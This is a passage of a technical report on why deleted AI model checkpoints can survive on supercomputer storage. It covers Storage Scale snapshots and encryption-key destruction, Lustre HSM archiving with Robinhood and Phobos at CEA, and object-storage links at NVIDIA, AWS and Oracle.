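IBM's *mmsnapdir command* explains how administrators can change where snapshots appear. One option adds a `.snapshots` entry to every directory, but `ls -a` doesn't list it. Another renames the entry, so a user who looks under the standard name finds nothing. By default, global snapshots appear only in the file system's top directory. A user who reaches a fileset through the NFS protocol may have no access to that directory, and in that case can't see the global snapshots that hold their deleted checkpoints.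 Users logged in to the cluster can run `mmsnapdir` with the `-q` option to display the current settings.

### One checkpoint in both kinds of snapshot

Suppose a team has an independent fileset at `/fs1/teamA`. The centre takes a fileset snapshot every night at 1 a.m. and keeps it for 7 days, the period NERSC uses for its snapshots. It also takes a global snapshot every Sunday at 2 a.m. and keeps it for 28 days. A job saves a 14 TB checkpoint on Friday, 6 March 2026, and the team deletes it at noon the following Tuesday.

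| Snapshots with the checkpoint | Location | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Fileset snapshots of 7, 8, 9 and 10 March | `/fs1/teamA/.snapshots` | 14 to 17 March |
| Global snapshot of 8 March | `/fs1/.snapshots` | 5 April |

All five snapshots point to the same blocks, so together they take up 14 TB, not 70 TB. A team that checks only its own `.snapshots` directory would conclude on 17 March that the checkpoint was gone, 19 days too early.

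The fileset's owner could delete the four fileset snapshots on 10 March without affecting other teams. Only root can delete the global snapshot, and deleting it also removes everybody else's recovery copies from that week. Even to delete fileset snapshots, the owner needs access to a node that can run commands on every other node without a password, which many centres would probably not give users.

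### Deleting one snapshot from a series

Deleting any four of the five snapshots in the example frees none of the checkpoint's 14 TB, because the remaining snapshot still needs the blocks. If an older snapshot needs a block from a deleted one, the file system reassigns the block to the older snapshot, much as DDN's version of ldiskfs does.

Once an administrator issues the command to delete a snapshot, nobody can recover it, according to IBM's *mmdelsnapshot command*. Storage Scale also closes any files that programs have open in the snapshot. A thief copying a checkpoint from it would therefore get an error, whereas after an ordinary `rm` a program can keep reading a file it already has open.

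Deleting a snapshot can take many hours on a large file system. If the node running the deletion or the node managing the file system fails, the snapshot can remain partly deleted with the status `DeleteRequired`. Users can no longer open it, but some of its blocks presumably stay in use until an administrator repeats the command or a later snapshot deletion cleans it up.

A file clone is a writable copy of one file that shares blocks with the original. If somebody has cloned a checkpoint from a snapshot, the administrator has to delete the clone or split it from its parent before deleting the snapshot. Splitting makes the clone independent, so the weights remain in it after the snapshot is deleted.

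### Scheduled deletion and protected snapshots

Storage Scale can create snapshots on a schedule and delete them after a set time. Falke (2024), in *preventing / delaying deletion of scheduled snapshots?*, described such a schedule at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. A faulty script had been deleting several users' files since about the end of June. The last snapshot taken before the deletions began was from 1 June, and the schedule was due to delete it on 1 August, six days after he wrote. He could not find a way to postpone its deletion in the graphical interface. The same schedule would have been too slow for a team that wanted its weights gone, because a checkpoint deleted on 2 June would have stayed in the snapshot for another 60 days.

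An administrator can also give a snapshot an expiration time, before which it can't be deleted. This protects the snapshot from mistakes and from attackers who want to destroy a centre's recovery copies, but it also means that a team can't have its weights removed early. Snapshots don't seem to be deleted automatically when they expire, because an IBM fault report describes an administrator waiting until the expiration time and then deleting the snapshot. The fault, fixed in Storage Scale 5.1.9.6, could give a new snapshot the previous one's expiration time. Administrators on older versions should check the recorded time before promising a team that a snapshot will be gone by a certain date.

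### Writable copies made from snapshots

Snapshots are read-only, but administrators can create a writable copy of one with Active File Management (AFM), a part of Storage Scale that shares files between file systems or clusters. Haustein and Puvvada (2024), in *Introducing the concept of “writable snapshots” with IBM Storage Scale*, describe the procedure:

1. An administrator takes a snapshot of the original file system or fileset.
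2. In a second file system, the administrator creates an AFM fileset that uses the snapshot as its source. It shows all the snapshot's files but contains none of their data.
3. When a program reads a file there, AFM copies the data from the snapshot into the second file system. Administrators can also copy files in advance.
4. If a program changes or deletes a file, this affects only the second file system.

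Haustein and Puvvada suggest the method for cloning databases and testing disaster recovery. An AI team could use it to evaluate an old checkpoint without touching the original storage. If the evaluation reads a trillion-parameter model's 2 TB of working weights, the second file system then also holds a copy of them, and it may have different administrators and its own snapshots. Deleting the original snapshot probably doesn't remove data that AFM has already copied, so an administrator would also have to delete the AFM fileset. IBM's *STXKQY_6.0.1*, the index of the manual for version 6.0.1, still lists the feature.

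AFM can also replicate a fileset to a second cluster for disaster recovery and take matching "peer snapshots" on both clusters, for example every 60 minutes. If a run saves a checkpoint every 40 minutes and keeps the last three, each one lasts two hours. Hourly peer snapshots would capture every checkpoint, and the team would have to delete copies from both clusters.

Users cannot delete some AFM snapshots. In *Deletion of a pcache snapshot?*, Hearns (2017) describes trying to remove an AFM fileset that was only a few days old. Storage Scale blocked the removal because the fileset had a snapshot, then blocked deletion of the snapshot because it was an internal one for recovery.

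### File keys and master keys

Because so many copies may exist, destroying an encryption key can be more practical than finding every block. Storage Scale offers file encryption in its Advanced and Data Management editions, and IBM's *Encryption* lists the feature's two purposes as secure storage and secure deletion.

The system uses two levels of keys. Each file has its own file encryption key, which encrypts the contents. A master encryption key then "wraps" the file key, which means that it encrypts the file key. The master key is on a separate key server, while the wrapped file key is in an extended attribute, a small record attached to the file, as IBM's *Preparation for encryption* explains. To read a checkpoint, a node does the following:

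1. It reads the wrapped file key from the file's attribute.
2. It gets the master key from the key server, or from its own cache if it has used the key recently.
3. It unwraps the file key and decrypts the data.

Administrators write a policy that determines which files Storage Scale encrypts and with which master key. Without that master key, nobody can unwrap the file key needed to read the 14 TB on disk.

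Encryption can also protect files when access controls are set incorrectly. *GPFS encryption with multiple remote tenants* describes a test in which an administrator deliberately gave one client cluster access to another customer's fileset. The cluster could list the fileset but couldn't read the encrypted files, because it couldn't access their master key. Storage Scale doesn't encrypt metadata such as file names, so a thief could still learn which checkpoints a team had saved.

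### IBM's secure-deletion procedure

Deleting an encrypted checkpoint with `rm` removes its name but leaves the master key on the server. Anyone who later recovered the blocks and the file's attribute, and could get the master key, could decrypt the weights. IBM therefore describes a procedure that destroys the master key while preserving the files that users still want. For a team with 100 checkpoints under one master key that wants to keep only three, it works like this:

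1. The team deletes the other 97 checkpoints.
2. An administrator creates a new master key and changes the encryption policy so that new files use it.
3. The administrator runs a second policy that scans all files, unwraps each file key with the old master key and wraps it again with the new one.
4. The administrator removes the old master key from the key server.
5. On every node that has ever read or written a file under the old key, the administrator runs a command that clears the key from the node's cache.

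The third step changes only the small wrapped keys, so saving the three checkpoints doesn't require re-encrypting and rewriting 42 TB. The scan skips the other 97 checkpoints because they no longer have names in the directory. Their file keys remain wrapped under the old master key, and removing that key makes the file keys useless.

Any current file that the scan misses also becomes unreadable once the old key is removed, so a careful administrator would first use the `mmlsattr` command to check that no current file still depends on that key.

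### Encrypted files in existing snapshots

Snapshots preserve files in encrypted form along with their wrapped keys. According to IBM's *Encryption and snapshots*, written for version 5.0.1, both reading and deleting these snapshots depend on the master keys that were in use at the time. Wrapping the current files' keys again doesn't update the snapshots. Destroying the old master key therefore has these effects:

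| Copy | Master key it depends on | After the old key is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Kept checkpoint in the team's directory | New | Readable |
| The same checkpoint in an earlier snapshot | Old | Unreadable |
| Deleted checkpoint in an earlier snapshot | Old | Unreadable |
| Kept checkpoint in a snapshot taken after the new wrapping | New | Readable |
| Unencrypted file in any snapshot | None | Readable |

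The team gets what it wanted for the deleted checkpoints, but it also loses the older recovery copies of the checkpoints it kept. Every other user whose files were under the same master key loses their older recovery copies too.

Administrators also can't delete the affected snapshots once the master key is unavailable, so IBM instructs them to delete all such snapshots beforehand. Current files can't be deleted either. If the team forgets to delete a 14 TB checkpoint and the scan misses it, the file becomes unreadable but still takes up space. IBM's *IJ25532*, a fault report from 2020, describes a related failure in version 4.2.3, in which one file with an invalid attribute caused an encryption-key error and kept administrators from deleting the snapshot that contained it.

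The safest order is therefore to delete the checkpoints, rewrap the remaining keys, delete the snapshots that depend on the old master key, and only then destroy that key. Encryption is thus less useful as a quick way to deal with snapshots, but it still helps with copies that remain after a snapshot is deleted, such as old blocks on a flash drive or encrypted data on a broken disk.

If a thief already has access to the storage, a centre might reasonably destroy the key first and accept that it can't remove the snapshots. Administrators can't delete protected snapshots before their expiration time, so they must either leave the weights readable until then or destroy the key and possibly never be able to delete the snapshots. These instructions come from an old version of the manual, so a centre on a current release should first test the procedure on a small fileset.

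Leaving the old master key in place risks making deleted checkpoints readable again. Restoring a global snapshot brings back the encrypted files together with their old keys, and anyone who has permission and access to the old master key can then read the files.

### NIST's conditions for cryptographic erase

IBM's procedure is a form of cryptographic erase, which NIST's guideline SP 800-88 accepts under certain conditions. According to NIST's announcement, the current version, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, September 2025), expands the types of key that an organization may destroy for this purpose, adds guidance on erasing keys, and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. Storage Scale's master keys are managed outside the device.

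BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, has published a summary of the final text. The July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard gives more detail on several conditions:

| Condition | What it means for Storage Scale |
|---|---|
| The encryption has a strength of at least 128 bits | AES, the cipher Storage Scale uses, meets this |
| The system encrypted all the sensitive data before storing them | Checkpoints from before the encryption policy don't qualify, nor do unencrypted copies |
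| The organization destroys the keys, including wrapping keys | Administrators must remove the master key from every key server, backup and node cache |
| The organization documents the operation | Administrators need a record of the keys, settings, steps and any errors |

In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against cryptographic erase if an organization stored sensitive data on a device before turning on encryption and didn't sanitize the device in between, or if nobody knows whether this happened. A centre that encrypts its Storage Scale system halfway through a training run can't get rid of the earlier checkpoints by destroying the keys.

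In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard also prefer sanitizing a whole device to sanitizing part of it, because sensitive data may have spread beyond the intended area. Destroying one team's master key affects only part of many drives. They accept that partial sanitization can be reasonable if the drives stay in the organization's possession and also hold other customers' data. They note that cryptographic erase may be the only practical option for cloud storage, where customers cannot access the physical drives.

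Private AI developers can follow the guideline voluntarily. US federal agencies must also use encryption modules validated under a separate federal standard, FIPS 140.

### Backed-up and cached keys

Administrators normally run more than one key server and back them up, because a centre can't risk losing its keys. If Storage Scale doesn't find a master key on the first server, it can search the others. Files can therefore still be decrypted after the key is removed from one server if another still has it, and restoring an old backup could bring the key back. The NIST draft warns against trusting cryptographic erase where backups or escrowed keys exist, unless the organization is confident about where they are and how it has managed them.

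IBM (2026) describes how administrators can move the keys for self-encrypting drives between three types of key storage without interrupting service. After a move, copies of the keys may remain on the old server and in its backups unless somebody deletes them.

IBM's command for clearing cached encryption keys works only on the node where an administrator runs it, so a system with 5,000 nodes may need it 5,000 times. An unreachable node could keep the key. In *Encryption key lifetime and cache questions*, Wahl (2025), an administrator at the Ohio Supercomputer Center, confirmed that the command can clear the cache without shutting down Storage Scale, but he found no figure in the documentation for how long nodes cache a key. Waiting for old keys to disappear by themselves is therefore unsafe, and administrators should keep a list of the nodes they have cleared.

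Rewrapping a file key does not change the key itself. An intruder who controlled a node could have unwrapped and saved a checkpoint's file key before administrators destroyed the master key. The file key is tiny, so it is much easier to smuggle out than 2 TB of weights. The intruder would still need the encrypted data, perhaps from a snapshot or a discarded drive.

### Unencrypted copies

Destroying a key has no effect on unencrypted copies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) recommends encrypting a full disk over encrypting individual files because an operating system may leave unencrypted versions of the files in temporary locations. Routine training on a supercomputer can also create such copies. For example, a job may save an unencrypted checkpoint to a node's local drive before copying it to an encrypted fileset.

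Storage Scale's local read-only cache can create another copy. The cache keeps recently used data on a flash drive in the node, and administrators can allow it to store the contents of encrypted files unencrypted. IBM's *Encryption and a local read-only cache (LROC) device* suggests protecting this data with a drive that encrypts everything it stores. But IBM warns that secure deletion is then no longer guaranteed, because Storage Scale doesn't manage the drive's key. After administrators destroy the master key, the drive may still be able to decrypt its cached part of the checkpoint.

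Destroying the master key of an encrypted fileset doesn't make copies in other file systems unreadable. A program that reads an encrypted checkpoint receives the decrypted contents. If it copies them to another file system, the copy is encrypted only if that system's own policy provides for it, and then with a different key. The same is probably true of AFM's writable copies.

### Keys shared by many files

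The way a centre assigns master keys determines how precisely it can destroy data. If one key covers the whole file system, removing a single checkpoint means rewrapping everybody's file keys and deleting every snapshot with files under the old key. Giving each team its own master key limits this work to that team's files. But a global snapshot contains files from all teams, so administrators must still delete the whole snapshot before destroying one team's key.

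IBM warns that several file systems can use the same master key, and that deleting it causes irreparable loss in all of them. Before deleting a file system's keys, administrators should list every master key its files use and check whether other file systems use any of them.

A team could plan for this by using a new master key each week. A run that saves 14 TB every 8 hours would put 21 checkpoints, or 294 TB, under each key. To keep one of them, an administrator would rewrap its file keys under a long-term master key. Once the team has deleted the other 20, destroying the weekly key would make anything left of them unreadable. If daily snapshots last 30 days, the team would have to keep the weekly key for about a month after the last deletion, until the snapshots that depend on it have expired.

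Each self-encrypting drive has its own encryption and holds pieces of many users' files. Destroying the drives' keys quickly clears a whole system or a drive that is leaving the building, but it can't remove a single checkpoint from a system in use. Tape-drive encryption has the same limitation if many files share a key.

### Proof that no key remains

An administrator can show that a key server no longer has a master key, but not that nobody copied it earlier. Copying is harder to rule out in Storage Scale because the nodes unwrap file keys themselves and so need the master key in their own memory. Someone with root access to a node might have saved the key, and the server's log would show only an ordinary request.

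A failed attempt to read an old file is also limited evidence that its key has been deleted. If the file is unreadable on every node, those nodes can't currently get the key, but a backup in a safe may still contain it. An independent check gives more assurance than the word of the administrator who deleted the key. Google Cloud uses independent verification to confirm that it has permanently deleted the encryption keys for its storage media. A supercomputing centre could have a second administrator check the key servers, the backups and the list of cleared nodes. It can also limit the number of machines to check by beforehand allowing only a team's own nodes to fetch its master key.

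## Lustre archiving at CEA and NVIDIA

Snapshots and trash cans keep deleted checkpoints inside the file system, while an archive keeps them in a separate system, usually on tape or in object storage. Lustre has been able to connect to such an archive through hierarchical storage management (HSM) since version 2.5, released in 2013. By default, deleting a file from Lustre leaves the archived copy in place. Removing that copy requires a separate rule, which often includes a delay of weeks or months.

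CEA, France's atomic energy commission, helped develop this software and uses it in its computing centres, which run weapons simulations as well as academic and industrial research. Its next large machine, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027 with more than 200 PB of storage. Courrier and Pateyron (2025) call the machine's planned bandwidth of over 3 TB/s "AI friendly" in *CEA site update*.

### From flash to tape at CEA

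CEA divides its storage into a scratch area with a purge, a permanent work area and a "store" area for final results. A file in the store area normally passes through four stages:

1. A job writes the file to flash drives, unless it asks for hard disks.
2. Robinhood, CEA's policy engine, has a group of worker machines move the file to hard disks.
3. HSM copies the file to the archive, where Phobos, CEA's archive software, first puts it on hard disks of its own.
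4. Phobos later moves it to tape.

The flash drives and hard disks in the first two stages belong to the same Lustre file system, which holds only one copy of the file, apart from old blocks on the flash. The third stage creates a second copy in a system with its own records and administrators.

CEA has more than 150 PB of tape storage. Exa, its largest system, produces 2.8 PB of data a week. A training run that saved a 14 TB checkpoint every 8 hours would add about a tenth as much.

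### The four HSM commands

HSM relies on three programs besides the file system itself. Degrémont (2013), in *Lustre/HSM Binding Is There!*, described them when he worked at CEA:

- **The coordinator** runs on the metadata server. It collects requests, drops duplicates and passes the rest on.
- **The copytool** carries the data between Lustre and the archive. It runs on an ordinary Lustre client, and each type of archive needs its own version.
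- **The policy engine** decides which files to archive, release or remove.

Administrators and users can also make requests by hand. The table follows a checkpoint through the four commands, with the flags that `lfs hsm_state` prints after each step:

| Step | Flags | Data on Lustre's drives | Data in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job saves the checkpoint | None | Complete | None |
| `lfs hsm_archive` | exists, archived | Complete | Complete |
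| `lfs hsm_release` | released, exists, archived | None | Complete |
| `lfs hsm_restore`, or a program reads the file | exists, archived | Complete | Complete |
| A program changes the file | dirty, exists, archived | New version | Old version |
| `lfs hsm_archive` again | exists, archived | New version | New version |
| `lfs hsm_remove` | None | Complete | None |

A released checkpoint keeps its name, size and permissions, so it looks normal in a directory listing. A program that reads it has to wait while the copytool brings the data back. The archive keeps its copy, so evaluating an old checkpoint once puts the weights in both Lustre and the archive again.

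According to the Lustre manual, writing to a released file or truncating it also triggers a restore. Someone who overwrites a released checkpoint before deleting it therefore makes Lustre fetch the weights from tape first. The overwrite changes only the copy on disk, and the archive still has the original.

`lfs hsm_remove` is the only one of the four commands that deletes the archived copy. Lustre does not allow this for a released file, because the archive has the only copy of its data. A team would have to restore all of a released 14 TB checkpoint before removing it this way.

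### What happens when a user deletes the file

When a user runs `rm` on an archived checkpoint, the following happens at a site with Robinhood:

1. Lustre deletes the file as it would any other, without contacting the archive. If the file was released, there is almost no disk space to free.
2. The metadata server adds the deletion to its changelog, a running record of changes to the file system. A flag in the entry shows that the archive still has a copy.
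3. Robinhood reads the entry and records the time of deletion in its database.
4. After a delay, Robinhood's `lhsm_remove` policy requests the removal, and the copytool deletes the copy from the archive.

A comment beside the flag in Lustre's source code reads "HSM cleaning needed". A patch by Lafoucriere (2013), in *staging/lustre/mdt*, added a matching flag for files that a rename replaces. Each time a training program replaces `latest.pt` by renaming a new file over it, it may leave behind an archived copy of the previous checkpoint.

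The first three steps don't remove anything from the archive. Lustre Wiki's *Architecture HSM Migration*, an early design document, left removal after an unlink to each site's policy. Lustre also has a setting, `hsm.remove_archive_on_last_unlink`, that makes the metadata server request removal as soon as a file loses its last link. It is off by default, and a site that turns it on can't count on the archive to recover files deleted by mistake.

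Robinhood's *Quick start* gives an example of removal rules with three different delays:

| Type of file | When Robinhood removes the archived copy | For a file deleted at noon on 6 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most files | After 30 days | 5 April 2026 |
| Documents and code | After 180 days | 2 September 2026 |
| Files in a class named "important" | Never | Never |

Each site chooses its own classes and delays. In this example, Robinhood checks the rules every hour, which adds little to the delay. The 180-day rule is misleadingly named `keep_1month`, so finding out how long a deleted checkpoint will last requires reading the rule's condition. The "important" class is a greater risk for model weights, because an administrator might reasonably put a project's final checkpoints there.

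A site can also leave out removal rules. Archiving and releasing still work, so users won't notice a difference, but the archive keeps every deleted checkpoint until somebody looks for copies without a matching file.

### Which checkpoints reach the archive

A policy engine archives a checkpoint only if it has existed for long enough. One of Robinhood's example policies archives files an hour after their last change and checks for new ones every 15 minutes. Degrémont's example waits 12 hours.

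The next table applies these two rules to the three training runs from the trash-can example, each of which keeps its last three checkpoints. It assumes that the copytool keeps up with new checkpoints and that the archive removes copies 30 days after deletion.

| Run | Time on Lustre | Deleted checkpoints in the archive, 1-hour rule | Deleted checkpoints in the archive, 12-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
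| 14 TB every 8 hours | 24 hours | 90 (1.26 PB) | 90 (1.26 PB) |
| 14 TB every 4 hours | 12 hours | 180 (2.52 PB) | Few or none |
| 11 TB every 40 minutes | 2 hours | 1,080 (11.9 PB) | None |

Frequent saving keeps most checkpoints out of the archive under the 12-hour rule but fills the archive quickly under the 1-hour rule. The last run would write about 4.6 GB/s to the archive continuously, enough to occupy 13 LTO-8 tape drives. A site that trains large models would probably notice the load and exclude checkpoints or lengthen the waiting time. As with the trash can, a run's last checkpoints are likely to end up in the archive under either rule.

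A team can keep checkpoints out of the archive by marking them before the policy engine processes them. Lustre's `noarchive` flag does this, and a training script could set it on each file right after saving it. Degrémont's sample policy also skips files whose `user.no_copy` attribute is 1, but the attribute works only at sites with such a rule. Neither method removes copies already in the archive.

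Release follows a different schedule. Robinhood's *Quick start* recommends starting to release files when a storage target is more than 95 percent full and stopping at 93 percent. On a system with plenty of free space, an archived checkpoint can therefore stay both on disk and in the archive for months.

### Requests that never reach the archive

Removal can fail even at a site with a sensible rule. The coordinator saves its requests and resumes them after the metadata server crashes, but an administrator can clear the whole list, including waiting removals, by setting `hsm_control` to `purge`. If an administrator only pauses the coordinator, new requests wait until it starts again.

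CEA uses an additional program, Coordinatool, to distribute the coordinator's requests among the copytools. *Lustre copytool "server"* (Martinet, 2021) describes separate queues for restoring, archiving and removing files. Administrators who want to confirm a removal may have to check Robinhood's database, Lustre's coordinator, Coordinatool and the archive.

An archived copy can also remain after the file is deleted if Robinhood loses its database or misses the changelog entry for the deletion. A new scan of Lustre won't find the deleted file, so Robinhood may never request the copy's removal. An administrator who still knows Lustre's internal identifier for the file can request the removal by hand. Otherwise, somebody has to compare the archive's full list of contents with the files on Lustre.

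### Who can read an archived checkpoint

Lustre's usual permissions apply to a checkpoint until its owner deletes it, even if its data are only on tape. A colleague with read permission, or a thief using a team member's account, can trigger a restore by opening and reading the file. The restore creates a changelog entry, and administrators can see the request in the coordinator's list while it is in progress. An unexpected restore of a year-old checkpoint might therefore alert administrators who monitor these records, but reading a checkpoint that is still on disk involves no HSM request.

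After the deletion, ordinary users can no longer reach the archived copy through Lustre. The archive's administrators can still access it, and so probably can anyone who takes over a machine running the copytool, because the copytool needs access to both systems. Lustre's standard copytool writes to any storage that looks like an ordinary directory tree, such as a network drive. At a site that uses it, the permissions on that directory determine who can read the deleted weights.

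A checkpoint that Lustre encrypted should be safer, provided that the copytool handles only the encrypted data. If the copytool reads the file with the key, it sends decrypted weights to the archive, which stores them unencrypted unless it has its own encryption. A centre would have to test which data the copytool reads before relying on key destruction for archived checkpoints.

### Rebuilding a deleted file with rbh-undelete

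The delay before removal gives administrators time to reverse a mistaken deletion. *Robinhood Policy Engine* (Degremont and Leibovici, 2013) describes this use. Robinhood version 3 includes a command for undoing deletions, `rbh-undelete`, which also appears in a CEA presentation (2017).

CEA is now rewriting Robinhood as a set of smaller tools. Courrier (2025), in *Robinhood 4*, listed a new `rbh-undelete` as future work in April 2025, along with the first version of the new policy engine. The tool would combine information from two places:

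1. Robinhood's database supplies what Lustre no longer has, such as the file's path, owner and permissions.
2. The archive supplies the contents.
3. The tool uses both to create the file on Lustre again.

Recovering and identifying an old checkpoint takes both the archived copy and the Robinhood database. An administrator without the database might find 14 TB of data in the archive but not know which project or training step it belonged to. If the archived copy is gone, the database contains only a description of the lost file. That description can outlast the weights, as NERSC's purge records can, so a team with secret projects should ask how long Robinhood keeps it.

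An administrator could restore a checkpoint without its owner's agreement, even if the owner had deliberately deleted it, perhaps while restoring a whole directory after an accident. The file would presumably return with its old permissions, so other members of the project could read it again. The owner can reliably prevent this only by removing the archived copy as well.

Robinhood 4 also lets users set an expiry date for a file or directory. It can list the expired files and delete or archive them, depending on the site's rules. A team could use this to clear old checkpoints from disk without having to remember them. Whether any archived copies remain would still depend on the removal policy.

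### Deletion in Phobos

CEA long used HPSS, tape-archive software from IBM and several US national laboratories, and wrote its own copytool for it. It is now replacing HPSS with Phobos, which it began developing in 2014. *Phobos* (Evraerd, 2025) dates the software's first use as a Lustre archive to 2022, at CEA's CCMD centre. Stanford University has used Phobos since 2023. CEA planned to have Phobos in full production at its two largest sites, Exa and TGCC, by early 2026.

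Phobos has its own undelete function. According to its README, `phobos delete` only marks an object as "deprecated". Anyone who can use Phobos can still retrieve the data by giving the object's identifier or version, and `phobos undelete` reverses the deletion. In March 2023, Phobos' *Store commands* stated that there was no way yet to remove an object completely. A later guide, Phobos' *Object management*, distinguishes this soft deletion from a hard deletion that permanently removes the data.

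What happens when Robinhood sends a removal request therefore depends on whether the copytool requests a soft or hard deletion. If the deletion is soft, the checkpoint is still available to Phobos's administrators after Robinhood's 30-day delay ends. A centre that promises to remove weights should check the copytool's settings and list the deprecated objects afterwards. Even after a hard deletion, the data may physically remain on the tape for a while, as in other tape archives.

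Phobos can also hold several copies of the same checkpoint:

- **Versions.** If a program changes a file and HSM archives it again, Phobos can store the new contents as a new version and keep the old one.
- **Named copies.** Since version 3.0, an object can have separate copies, for example one on disk called "cache" and one on tape called "archive". Administrators can delete either copy and keep the other. Evraerd also suggests using copies to mirror data between sites.
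- **Mirrored tapes.** Phobos can write the same data to two or more tapes. Another layout splits each object into two parts and adds a third for error correction, so that any two of the three are enough to rebuild it.

These layouts affect how much a thief could recover from one stolen tape. An LTO-10 tape holds at least 30 TB, enough for two full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. Phobos writes its tapes in LTFS, an open format, so a thief with a suitable drive could probably read a mirrored tape without Phobos unless CEA had encrypted it. With the split layout, a thief would need two tapes to recover the whole checkpoint.

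### The old HPSS tapes

Evraerd presents Phobos's copy function as a way to import data from HPSS. Copying a tape doesn't erase it, so every checkpoint that CEA transfers stays in both archives until somebody erases, overwrites or destroys the old tape. Neither Evraerd nor Courrier and Pateyron say what CEA does with those tapes. Keeping them until staff have checked the new copies would be sensible, but it would also preserve old weights for longer.

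CEA is changing tape generations at about the same time, from LTO-8 to LTO-10. LTO-10 drives can't read or write older tapes. An archive normally overwrites old data when it reuses a tape, but it can't do this once the centre retires its last compatible drives. The old tapes then keep their contents until someone destroys them or erases them on other equipment.

Deleting a file can also leave a copy in HPSS. Lustre records an archive number with each file and sends requests to the copytool for that number. Once CEA has switched a file to Phobos, a removal request presumably goes to Phobos and leaves the HPSS copy in place. If an owner deleted a checkpoint shortly before the switch, its only copy may be in HPSS. If CEA then shuts down the HPSS copytool before Robinhood's delay is over, there is no copytool to receive the removal request.

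Courrier and Pateyron planned to copy one of CEA's store file systems and wrote that preserving the HSM state of all the files would need "extra care". A file copied with the wrong state could lose its link to the archive, and deleting it later would then leave the archived data in place.

### NVIDIA's checkpoint migration

AI companies are more likely to put object storage than tape behind Lustre. An object store keeps files in buckets, and programs usually reach it through S3, an Amazon interface that many other products also support. Slides from EOFS (2024), the European organization for open file systems, describe an S3 copytool that lets HSM send files to such a store. The four commands work as they do with tape. If a user deletes the checkpoint from Lustre, the object stays in the bucket until the copytool receives a removal request.

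NVIDIA has worked on moving checkpoints to object storage automatically. Degrémont, who had by then left CEA for NVIDIA, spoke about this at the Lustre User Group meeting in April 2025. The Lustre Wiki's *LUG 2025 Agenda* (2025) lists his talk as "Streamlining AI Checkpoints: Automatic Data Migration to Object Store". A year earlier, Degrémont and Dauchy had described NVIDIA's training platform as 576 machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 4,608 GPUs.

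It is unclear from the agenda whether NVIDIA's method uses HSM or whether deleted checkpoints survive in the bucket. If the method uses HSM, their survival depends on a removal policy like Robinhood's. If NVIDIA wrote a separate program that only copies new files, deleting the original would not affect the object, and NVIDIA would need another rule to clear the bucket.

Most object stores offer such a rule, which deletes objects a fixed number of days after their creation, whether or not the original is still on Lustre. This gives a team a deletion deadline that doesn't depend on Robinhood or a copytool. But the rule can also delete the only copy of a released checkpoint, and Lustre would still list the file after its contents were gone.

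### Lustre services from Amazon and Oracle

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out Lustre file systems as FSx for Lustre and lets customers link them to S3 buckets. In a guide to storing checkpoints, AWS describes customers who use Lustre for speed and S3 for cheap long-term storage. Its example is a 100-billion-parameter model with a 1 TB checkpoint. This size is based on 10 bytes per parameter and excludes the 4-byte master copy of the weights, which would raise the total to 1.4 TB.

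AWS recommends automatic export to the bucket, and customers choose whether it covers new files, changed files, deleted files or any combination. If they include deletions, deleting a checkpoint from Lustre also deletes the object from the bucket. If they select only new and changed files, the bucket keeps every exported checkpoint.

Customers can also export a single file with `lfs hsm_archive`, as AWS's *Exporting files using HSM commands* explains. The file then shows the same "exists archived" state as at CEA. If deletions aren't exported automatically, the object presumably stays in the bucket after the user deletes the file.

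Even an automatic deletion may not destroy the data. If the customer has turned on versioning for the bucket, an ordinary delete request only hides the object behind a marker, and S3 keeps the old version. Anyone with the right permissions can still retrieve it. To remove the weights permanently, the customer has to delete that specific version or set a rule that expires old versions.

Oracle added a link between its Lustre service and its object storage on 29 October 2025, according to Oracle's *Sync with Object Storage* (2025). A customer connects a Lustre directory to a bucket, with up to 10 such links per file system. Despite the feature's name, it copies files, and the customer starts each import or export. In the announcement, Oracle mentions AI checkpoints as a use and describes rules for skipping or overwriting files that already exist at the destination, but no rule for deleting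 files. A checkpoint that a user deletes from Lustre therefore most likely stays in the bucket.

If a team exports a directory to a bucket, deletes an old checkpoint from Lustre and then imports the bucket again, Oracle's service would presumably copy the checkpoint back to Lustre. The rule for skipping existing files wouldn't prevent this, because the checkpoint is no longer on Lustre. To keep it from returning, the team has to delete it from the bucket before the next import.

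## Tape and object storage behind IBM Storage Scale

Storage Scale can move files to tape or object storage and free their disk space, much as Lustre does with HSM. When a user deletes an archived checkpoint, Lustre records the deletion in its changelog. Many Storage Scale sites instead detect deletions by comparing a list of files on disk with a list of files on tape, sometimes only a few times a year. Some sites also back up the same files to tape, so one checkpoint can have several tape copies that expire under different rules.

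### How policy rules choose files

Storage Scale has its own policy engine, which administrators program with rules that resemble database queries. Haustein (2024), in *IBM Storage Scale Information Lifecycle Management Policies*, compares the engine to a database because it can search file attributes, such as path, size and dates, without browsing directories. A rule can move matching files from a group of disks to an "external pool", such as a tape system.

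IBM's own software for this is now called Storage Protect. Haustein and Müller-Wicke (2020), in *Deploying a Solution that Combines IBM Spectrum Protect for Space Management*, give two example rules:

- **By age.** On a schedule, the engine migrates files that nobody has accessed for more than 30 days.
- **By fullness.** When the disks are 90 percent full, the engine migrates files until usage falls to 70 percent.

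They recommend the age rule for routine use and the fullness rule as a last resort, because a sudden migration can slow down other work. Under the age rule, as with a long waiting time on Lustre, usually only a run's last checkpoints reach tape, about a month after their last use. The fullness rule can send any checkpoint to tape, however new.

Some sites copy every file to tape. IBM's disaster-recovery method for very large file systems, SOBAR, requires this because it backs up only the file system's metadata and relies on the tape copies for the contents.

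### On disk, on both, or on tape

A file is always in one of three states:

| State | IBM's name | Data on disk | Data on tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| On disk only | Resident | Complete | None, or an outdated copy |
| On both | Premigrated | Complete | Complete |
| On tape only | Migrated | None, or the first part of the file | Complete |

A migrated file leaves a stub on disk with its name, size and the identifier of its tape copy. As on Lustre, reading the file brings its data back to disk and leaves the tape copy in place, so the file becomes premigrated.

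If a program changes the file, the file becomes resident again, but the old tape copy remains until the site next compares its lists. Unlike on Lustre, cutting a migrated file to zero length normally doesn't trigger a recall, but it doesn't remove the tape copy either.

Destroying Storage Scale's master key may not make the tape copy unreadable, because the migration software, like other programs, probably receives decrypted data.

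### What "purge" means in GHI

Other sites connect Storage Scale to HPSS through an interface called GHI. Its documentation uses several words differently from Storage Scale's, as the glossary in HPSS Collaboration's *GHI Management Guide* (2025) explains:

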